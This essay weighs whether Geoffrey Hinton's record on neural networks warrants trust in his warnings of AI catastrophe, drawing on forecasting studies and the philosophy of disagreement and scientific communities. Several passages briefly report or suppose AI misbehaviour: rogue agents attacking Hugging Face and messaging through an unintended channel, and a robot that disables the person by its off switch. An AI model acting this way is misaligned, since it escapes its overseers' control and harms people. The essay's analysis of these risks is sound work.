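For example, two forecasters might receive the same rough estimate of a figure that is normally close to zero. The true figure has a standard deviation of 1 (about two-thirds of the time it lies between −1 and 1), and the estimate typically misses it by another 1. The careful forecaster halves every estimate because estimates are unreliable, while the bold one reports them unchanged. Over many forecasts, the bold one's average squared error is twice as large. But in a freak year when the true figure is 3, the bold forecaster has a 69% chance of having predicted at least 2.5, and the careful one has a 2% chance.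 Anyone who chooses the forecaster who predicted the freak year will almost certainly choose the worse one.

The finding doesn't fully apply to the Canadian researchers. The economists made many short-term numerical forecasts, and a bold forecaster could correctly predict an extreme figure just by overreacting to noise. Hinton held one belief for decades, gave reasons for it and ran experiments to test it. Neural networks also kept improving for more than a decade after 2012, so results supported his belief many times, not just in one unusual year.

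Hinton's other mistaken bets were those of a bold forecaster, who follows a promising idea a long way before doubting it. He put his hopes in Boltzmann machines and thought backpropagation was silly, and in 2017 he expected capsules to repeat the success of neural networks. This temperament is excellent in a researcher, because a field needs people who will spend years on ideas that probably won't work, and their failures do little harm. When a researcher like this warns of catastrophe, his boldness is a reason to take the warning seriously but give less weight to how confident he is.

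### From one subject to another

When Hinton won the Nobel Prize, Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, objected that being good at advancing AI models doesn't make him the right person to ask about their consequences for society. The Observation Deck likewise argues that Hinton makes claims far outside his own field.

Goldman's paper lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to judge experts who disagree: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, qualified people's opinions of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

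Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful evidence for deciding which experts to trust, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can judge today. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but they can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. The record has to cover the subject in dispute, though, and nobody has a record of predicting whether a new technology will destroy humanity. Hinton's successes concern what networks can learn. They are relevant to how capable AI will become, but hardly relevant to what goals training will give it or whether governments and companies will keep it under control.

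The other tests don't settle the matter. Surveys show experts widely divided. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, so it doesn't favour one of them over the others, and it recognised their work on neural networks rather than their views on AI's dangers. Hinton has less to gain financially than the other two, who lead organisations built on their opposing views, although his warnings have brought him a great deal of attention. NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* reports the investor Michael Burry's theory that AI companies' leaders warn of doom to hide a slowdown in progress or to raise their valuations before they sell shares. That theory can't explain Hinton's warnings, because he is a retired professor.

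The remaining evidence is the arguments themselves, which are unusually easy for outsiders to judge in this dispute, although Goldman expects arguments to be the hardest evidence for them to use. The arithmetic of Russell's coffee robot takes a few lines, and anyone can follow LeCun's answer about adding a penalty and see where it has problems. A newspaper reader today can judge quite a lot of the case for catastrophe without knowing who made it, whereas a reader in 1995 could not have judged whether non-convex training would scale.

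Disconnect also accuses Hinton of falling for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output sounds human. The name comes from a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, though it understood nothing. The accusation may be fair about some of Hinton's anecdotes. But he has studied whether networks represent meaning since his family trees work of 1986, so any credibility his expertise gives him should apply to that question.

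Linus Pauling's career shows how unreliable success in one subject can be as a guide to whether someone is right about another. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for his work on chemical bonds. In 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists, and his concern about fallout was well founded. In the 1970s he began to claim that large doses of vitamin C helped people with advanced cancer, but two Mayo Clinic trials found no benefit from taking it by mouth. His reputation in chemistry was the same both times, so someone deciding whether to believe him would have learned much more from the evidence on radiation and vitamins than from his reputation.

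The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar on a larger scale. He collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who combined several. Forecasting how a neural network will behave isn't much like forecasting an election, but several premises in the case for catastrophe are about governments and companies, and Tetlock's result applies directly to those.

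### What they got wrong about AI

Past forecasts about the effects and limits of AI are closer to the subject than a bet on neural networks in 1995.

| Forecast | What happened | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015: the kind of AI that worried Bostrom would come "no sooner than 2070" | By May 2023 he expected AI more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years | Probably far too slow |
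| Bengio, 2016: machines learn too slowly and narrowly for fears of runaway self-improvement | He withdrew his reassurance after ChatGPT | Too slow |
| Hinton, 2016: within five years, or possibly ten, deep learning would do better than radiologists | Networks now help to read scans, and demand for radiologists has grown | Too fast |
| LeCun, 2022: text alone could never teach a model that an object moves with the table it stands on | Models answered such questions within about a year | Too slow |

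Critics most often mention Hinton's advice about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now", and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He was predicting that networks would outperform radiologists, and he allowed that this might take ten years. The Observation Deck overstates this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. But his advice was as bad as the critics say. By 2025 American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

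His mistake was partly about medicine. Researchers who followed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver found that the radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on tasks such as supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. If a network did all the interpreting instantly, a department could handle the same workload with about 64% of its radiologists. But cheaper and faster scans encourage doctors to order more. Hospitals also need somebody to take legal responsibility for the result.

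The technical half of the forecast has been more accurate. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI had 44% fewer scans to read and found 29% more cancers than those working in the usual way. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

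Some commentators use the episode to dismiss Hinton's warnings. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, treats it as a lesson about "AI doomerism" in general. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the images, so the shortage is not evidence against it.

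In 2015, Hinton gave 2070 as his date for human-level AI. In May 2023 his forecast was 2028 to 2043. Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026), an Austrian newspaper article from late October, puts superintelligence ten years away in its headline, or about 2036, which is roughly the middle of his 2023 range. The date came forward by at least 34 years over 11 years, and nearly all of that change happened before the summer of 2023. He was right to change his mind when the evidence changed. But in 2015 he already had his whole record on neural networks, including ImageNet, and it didn't help him foresee what networks would do within the next eight years.

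LeCun's mistake was the most confident of the four. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because no text explains something so obvious. Answering the question correctly in words may not amount to understanding tables, but LeCun chose the example because he expected models to fail at it. His current reassurance also depends partly on what language models can't do, so this error counts against it more directly than Hinton's prediction about radiologists counts against his warnings.

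Three of the four forecasts underestimated the technology, and the fourth overestimated how quickly it would displace people. Four examples prove little, especially when journalists picked them because they were wrong. They give a weak reason to take these researchers seriously when they predict that AI will soon be more capable, and to be warier of their predictions about what it will do to institutions. The argument for expecting a catastrophe depends on both kinds of prediction.

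Hinton's forecast of an AI Chernobyl has a deadline, the end of 2027, but he said only that the disaster "may" come by then, so a quiet 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report of the Guardian interview in which he made the forecast, quotes the "may" but says in its headline that he expects the disaster within 14 months. If he had attached a probability, the forecast could at least be scored.

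### Huang's charge and Hinton's answer

Huang made the bluntest attack on Hinton's record in the interview with Klein. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he said of Hinton, as quoted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He called the estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction "not grounded on science". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo.tv, 2026) quotes him as adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), which reported the attack on 23 September, also includes his complaint that predictions of doom "are hurtful".

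Huang's claim is false as a statement about all of Hinton's predictions. He is also an odd person to make it, since Nvidia owes much of its fortune to the success of neural networks, and in 2009 Hinton was telling a conference to buy its cards. But the remark about scientists is a fair criticism of the argument from track record, because winning a Nobel Prize doesn't give a scientist evidence for a guess.

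Hinton told NDTV that his 10–20% figure is closer to a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who put the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at zero, has no data for his number either. Geo.tv reports that Hinton argued on CNN that nobody can calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, and that Huang's confidence was therefore misplaced.

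The two figures cover different periods, so they conflict less than they appear to in headlines. A 10–20% risk spread evenly over 30 years comes to 1.4–3% for the four years to 2030, and Hinton expects the most dangerous systems to arrive later than that. Someone could consistently believe the risk is close to zero until 2030 and 10% by mid-century.

Hinton gave his main reply in a Guardian interview published on 13 October. He said he wasn't predicting anything specific. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

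The bus comparison works as an argument about how to respond to a 10% risk, since few people would accept one for themselves, let alone for everybody. But it gives no evidence that the risk from AI is 10%. Bus companies have records of millions of journeys, and inspectors can examine the brakes, but AI has no equivalent. Passengers also lose very little by staying off a bus, while giving up AI would mean giving up whatever good it might do, which Hinton thinks could be considerable.

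If the 10–20% is a way of saying "serious" and not a forecast, as his reply suggests, then people can't cite his record at forecasting as evidence that it is accurate. Waiting won't show whether it was accurate either. If something terrible has happened by 2054, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates. If nothing terrible has happened, somebody who said 10% will look almost as good as somebody who said 1%, because they gave the actual outcome probabilities of 90% and 99%.

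Hinton made a stronger point about less drastic events, which can be checked. According to Constantin, he told the Guardian that rogue agents communicating with one another had sounded like science fiction until recently, and that now "it's all happened". The agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged messages through a channel nobody had meant them to use. This is better evidence for the warnings than Hinton's work on neural networks, because it concerns the behaviour the warnings are about. But much of the credit for foreseeing such behaviour should go to people like Bostrom and Russell, who did not make their names in neural networks and who argued years earlier that systems pursuing goals would resist limits on what they could do. A list of authorities chosen for anticipating the dangers would therefore differ from one chosen for anticipating the technology.

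Hinton also attacked Huang's motives, telling NDTV that Huang has "a large financial interest" in avoiding a slowdown because he wants to sell more chips. Huang does have that interest, which is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists likewise doesn't show that his warnings are wrong.

On the day the interview appeared, Hinton and Bengio signed a letter with about 400 other scientists. According to Constantin, it calls for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record each containment failure. The public would learn more about the danger from a few years of such records than from the signers' reputations.

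### Hinton's allowance for other people's views

Some of Hinton's admirers rely on his judgement more than he does. In 2024 he said that he privately put the risk above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure in public to allow for the views of people he knows who think it is smaller.

Some philosophers hold the equal weight view, which says that someone who disagrees with an equally well-informed and careful person should give that person's opinion as much weight as her own. Hinton seems to go further and give his own opinion less weight than his colleagues'. If his own estimate is 50% and his more relaxed colleagues say 1%, an equal average would be 25.5%. To reach 15%, the middle of his public range, he would have to give his own estimate a weight of two-sevenths.

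Combining Hinton's public figure with other people's can therefore count the sceptics' views twice. A listener who hears 15% from Hinton and 1% from a sceptical colleague might average them to get 8%, but Hinton's 15% already takes the sceptics into account. Averaging the two men's own opinions, before any adjustment, would have given about 25%. Surveys of experts have the same problem whenever respondents adjust their answers towards what they think their colleagues believe.

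The argument from track record is that people should trust Hinton because he didn't give way to majority opinion. That is hard to square with the weight he now gives to his colleagues' doubts about the dangers of AI. If he had treated their doubts about neural networks the same way in 1995, he might have put the chance of success quite low, though he could still have kept working on them. A researcher may reasonably spend a career on an idea with a one in ten chance of working, if success would matter enough and few others are trying. Newell wanted one neural network researcher at Carnegie Mellon for much the same reason, although he thought the approach was nonsense.

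Hinton's decades of persistence show that he thought neural networks were worth the effort, but not how likely he thought they were to succeed. He has often sounded certain, especially in retrospect, but he and his colleagues left few written probabilities from the years when neural networks were out of favor. The dinner bets that Jackel and Vapnik made at Bell Labs are among the few exceptions, and both men lost.

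## Does it matter that belief in neural networks depended on where one worked?

A graduate student who joined Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in 1995 would probably have come to believe in neural networks, while the same student at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory would probably have learned to doubt them. The contrast is between laboratories, not cities, since Toronto also had leading specialists in logic and Michael Jordan was training networks in another MIT department. The student's view would have depended on where they worked, which is no reason to believe anything about neural networks.

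A belief that depends on where people work is easy to dismiss as an accident of geography. Critics now make a similar argument against warnings of AI catastrophe, which they trace to the circles where those warnings first spread.

### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim, as Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences*. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements that are true because of how the world is ("some bachelors are tall"). He later realised that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept it, while those from Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked it, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted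 the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and he found that "disturbing".

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who discover that their upbringing led them to a belief should be no less confident in it, as long as they have good reasons for it. They can simply count their upbringing as luck.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argued instead that the cause of a belief is troubling only when it points to some other problem, usually disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able people who know the same arguments reject his conclusion. White tested this by imagining that Harvard had no graduate students, but that any it admitted would come to reject the distinction. He granted that Cohen should still worry, but thought the worry would be about disagreement with people who might have existed.

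Vavova replies that the causes of a belief can matter even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, its people would all agree, but they would have reason to doubt their beliefs once they found out. In her main example, volunteers read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people and find it convincing. The experimenters then write to say that they used subliminal images to prime half the volunteers to find the data convincing, and that they can't reveal which half. A volunteer can't reasonably answer, "Pet therapy does work, so I must have been in the other half," because that reasoning assumes the belief in question.

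Vavova's rule is that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error doesn't count, which answers White's concern that a stricter rule would undermine nearly everything anyone believes. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. If the disputed question has a right answer, one of them was teaching a mistake, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have become less sure. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to adopt their teachers' mistakes.

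### What the Toronto laboratory supplied

The Toronto student's belief turned out to be true, so a belief can depend on where a person works and still be true. But its truth doesn't show that the student was justified in holding it, since someone can believe a true thing only because an impressive professor said it.

By Vavova's rule, the student should have asked whether Toronto was a worse place than MIT to judge neural networks. This case differs from Cohen's because the two laboratories did not have the same evidence. Hinton's students learned how to get networks to train, a skill few people elsewhere had, and saw for themselves what well-trained networks could do. The computer vision researcher whose own laboratory had tried these networks and failed couldn't easily tell whether the idea was wrong or his laboratory had carried it out badly, while a student who had seen a network succeed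 knew that the idea could work.

The MIT student also had relevant knowledge, and knew more about rival methods. A few working networks in 1995 were evidence only that the method was better than its reputation, not that it would one day take over vision, speech and language. A student who believed it would had gone beyond the evidence in the laboratory, and was relying on Hinton's judgement or on the argument that the brain is also a network.

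Loyalty to Hinton may explain some of the group's belief in neural networks, but its members' agreement was at least partly a response to evidence, because experiments could still change their minds. Mel Silverman noticed that the others at his Vancouver meeting fell silent when Hinton spoke, as one would expect around what Vavova calls a guru. But loyal followers don't usually publish results that make the guru's favourite method unnecessary. Bengio's group did so in 2011, when it showed that deep networks could do without pretraining, and Hinton and his own students left pretraining out of their ImageNet entry a year later.

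### Students who arrived convinced

Belief can also vary by place without anyone changing their mind there. Suppose 100 students begin graduate work in AI, and ten of them already believe in neural networks. Eight of those ten go to Toronto, along with two of the other 90. Before anyone has attended a lecture, 80% of the new students in Toronto are believers, compared with about 2% everywhere else.

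Hinton and LeCun both believed in neural networks before they worked in Toronto. Hinton formed his belief as a student in Edinburgh, and LeCun had already published his own version of backpropagation. LeCun went to Toronto partly because of his belief, so it would be unfair to say that he held it only because he had worked there.

This removes one objection but doesn't explain why they believed in neural networks in the first place. Hinton's main reason was that brains learn by changing the connections between neurons, which a student in Cambridge, Massachusetts could have known just as easily. Self-selection also makes people less likely to hear good objections, because they work with others who already agree with them.

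### Why a field gains from disagreement

A field may need people in different places to believe different things, even if some of them are being unreasonable. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave an example from chemistry in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), quoted in the blog post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If all chemists follow the evidence, they all change sides as soon as they hear the result. Both before and after the change, nobody works on the less favoured theory, even though it has nearly an even chance of being right.

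An example with invented figures shows the harm in this. Ten researchers work on a problem that exactly one of two methods can solve. Each researcher using the right method has an independent 30% chance of solving it, so if n of them use it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Chance that each method is the right one | All ten on the favourite | Best split | Chance of success with that split |
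|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 50% | Five and five | 83% |
| 90% and 10% | 87.5% | Eight and two | 89.9% |

Even a method with a 10% chance of working should get two of the ten researchers, although they will probably fail. By this reasoning, Allen Newell was sensible to want one neural network researcher at Carnegie Mellon.

Kitcher thought the desire for credit could split researchers usefully between methods. Suppose everyone who solves the problem shares the credit equally. In the 51–49 case, each of ten people working on the favoured method can expect about 5% of the credit, and the first to switch can expect nearly 15%, so people will switch. In the 90–10 case, each can expect about 9% by staying and only 3% by switching, so an ambitious researcher will stay. The unpopular method then gets tried only if someone is stubborn or a funder pays for it.

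These calculations assume that everyone knows the odds, but in 1995 nobody did. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who with Ryan Muldoon has criticised Kitcher's model, describes an alternative in which possible approaches are points on a landscape and researchers learn how good each one is by exploring.

### Four researchers and an unlucky trial

In Kitcher's account, researchers sometimes have to work on a method they think is wrong. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, proposed limiting what researchers hear from each other, so that both methods stay in use while everyone pursues the one they think is better.

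In his example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that may be better or worse. Testing the old treatment tells them nothing about the new one. Researchers A, B, C and D initially give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better, so only C and D test it. It is in fact better, but both get disappointing results. Each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D's odds begin at 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. One bad result reduces them to 1.29, a probability of 56%, and two reduce them to 0.86, or 46%.

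If all four share their results, everybody drops below 50%. If they instead stand in a line in the order C, A, B, D and hear only from their neighbours, each learns of just one bad result.

| Researcher | Starting belief | Everyone hears everything | Each hears only neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 25% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

The fully connected group abandons the better treatment for good, because nobody will test it again. Two bad results in a row happen 16% of the time. In the line, D keeps testing. If her next two results are good, she reaches 74%, and B, who hears about them, reaches 59% and starts testing too. But there is a 40% chance that D's next result is bad, in which case she gives up like the others.

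Zollman ran thousands of computer simulations of a more general version. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher hears from two neighbours, found the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. They were also much slower, because good results spread around the ring no faster than bad ones. He then tried every arrangement of up to six researchers and found that fewer connections generally made a group more reliable but slower.

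*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) gives a real example from medicine, taken from Zollman's later work. In the early twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they settled on acid. The study was flawed, but Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not overturn it until the 1980s. If fewer people had read it, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria. *Perceptrons* influenced neural network research in a similar way, although its theorems were correct and people read too much into them.

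### When less communication helps

Zollman wrote that his ranking of the networks held for any setting of the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit of fewer connections usually disappeared. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50% and the better one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, raising the better method's rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% or more eliminated the advantage.

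Adding researchers also reduced the ring's advantage. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group, and few fields would wait that much longer to avoid an error that happens less than 1% of the time.

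Limiting communication therefore helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the methods are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that this is odd advice, since it tells people who are short of data to ignore some of it. They prefer stubborn researchers, who see all the results but keep testing an unpromising method for longer, or a rule that nobody may reject a method before collecting a certain amount of data.

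Stubbornness can go too far when researchers are also isolated. In later work quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman writes that limited information and extreme starting beliefs each help a group keep considering different ideas, but that the two together do worse than either alone because people hold on to bad ideas for too long.

Experiments on whether people solve problems better in loosely connected groups have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six built up inventions step by step. Loosely connected teams were much more likely to reach the most advanced inventions, because small groups within them explored different routes and then combined what they had found. In another experiment, poorly connected groups solved problems less well.

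### How well the Canadian case fits

In the late 1990s, the study of deep neural networks met all three conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues identified. Only a handful of groups could train the networks well, data sets were small, and neural networks and support vector machines performed about equally well on handwritten digits. Also, as in Zollman's example, people who gave up on neural networks stopped producing evidence about them, so they could hardly discover that they had given up too soon.

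But the group persisted despite knowing about the discouraging results, some of which LeCun and Bengio had published themselves. Its members were therefore the stubborn researchers whom Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. The 2004 programme paid them to talk to each other more often, rather than isolating them.

Researchers' separation from one another did real damage with backpropagation, which several people worked out independently before 1986. Better communication would have saved some of them from repeating the work and might have brought the revival of neural networks forward by years.

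The models also give each method a fixed success rate, so a better method can do badly only through bad luck. But neural networks really were about as good as support vector machines on the data that researchers had in 1998, and they pulled ahead when data and computing power grew. More trials in 1998 would have confirmed the tie. Unlike its critics, the group correctly anticipated how the method would change with scale, and neither Kitcher's model nor Zollman's includes that kind of foresight.

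The history is therefore a better argument for tolerating stubborn researchers than for keeping them apart. Wu and O'Connor think funding bodies are among the most promising ways to keep unpopular approaches going. The grants that supported Hinton while neural networks were out of favor kept one such approach going, whether or not anyone intended it.

A field that assigns two of its ten researchers to a long shot should still expect them to fail. Similarly, a society that estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% has good reason to pay people to study it, but paying them doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

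### Where the warnings came from

The best-known attempt to explain fear of an AI catastrophe by its origins is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that this fear and the race to build human-level AI both grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. These include transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve human beings; effective altruism, the effort to work out how to do the most good; and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres think that both the race and the fear divert attention from the harm AI companies are doing now.

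Much of their account of the modern arguments' origins is accurate. Nick Bostrom, whose book brought those arguments to a wide audience, has been a leading transhumanist and helped found longtermism, and donors linked to effective altruism have paid for a large share of the research. But the idea dates from before most of the seven were born. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a badly chosen purpose too fast for anyone to stop them.

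If a person's friends, job and grants all depend on taking the danger seriously, that person might believe in it whether or not it is real. Under Vavova's rule, this is an independent reason to give their opinion less weight, much as LeCun's company is a reason to be careful with his. It doesn't affect arguments that outsiders can check for themselves. For example, Russell's robot does better by disabling the person near its off switch, whether or not one accepts longtermism.

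Defenders of the warnings often reply that Hinton and Bengio came to them as outsiders. Neither made his career among effective altruists or transhumanists, and both had much to lose by concluding that their life's work was dangerous. Hinton's comparison of digital networks with brains came from his own research at Google and could not have come from Bostrom.

Other parts of their case are less independent. Hinton talked to Bostrom in 2015 and later made the argument Bostrom had popularised about why a system would seek control. Bengio took part in the 2019 debate in which Russell defended the same idea. The open letters that Bengio signed in 2015 and 2023 both came from the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and Torres place within the movement. The institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, were among the first donors to LawZero. The donations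 came two years after Bengio began his warnings, so they can't have caused them, but they show how closely he now works with people from that movement.

The clearest recent sign of a shared source is a change in Hinton's view of how soon people might lose control of AI. In November 2026 the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying a report in the Daily Mail, described his reaction to Paul Christiano's lectures in Toronto. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, and has long had ties to effective altruism. He told his audience that the risk of losing control of AI within three years was high. Hinton said that he had been warning people it could happen within ten years, whereas Christiano talks about the next 18 months, which Hinton called terrifying. Hinton now takes the shorter timescale seriously, and he planned to raise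 these concerns with European leaders at a meeting in Dublin.

It is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a well-informed colleague. But a politician in Dublin who hears the shorter timescale from both men should count it as one forecast, mostly Christiano's, rather than two. The report gives no reason to doubt the independence of Hinton's original concern, which he had announced more than three years earlier.

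The order of events is the best evidence that something besides those ideologies changed their minds. Both men had encountered the arguments about control by 2019 and carried on with their research. If the arguments alone had been enough to alarm them, they should have spoken up years earlier. They did so only after language models had improved far faster than they expected. They seem to have borrowed much of the argument about control but judged the models' capabilities for themselves.

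### Same training, opposite views

Cohen noticed that Oxford and Harvard philosophers tended to take different sides. The Canadian researchers show no such pattern. LeCun has worked with both Hinton and Bengio but rejects their fear of extinction, and the younger researchers whom Hinton and Bengio trained are divided too. Training in this tradition doesn't by itself explain either view, so neither side can dismiss the other's view as a product of its schooling.

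Nearly all of them believe that machines will eventually match or surpass human intelligence. LeCun believes this as firmly as Hinton does, although he expects it to take longer and to need a different design. If a background in neural networks has biased these researchers, the bias is more likely to be in this belief, and their agreement on it is weaker evidence than it seems.
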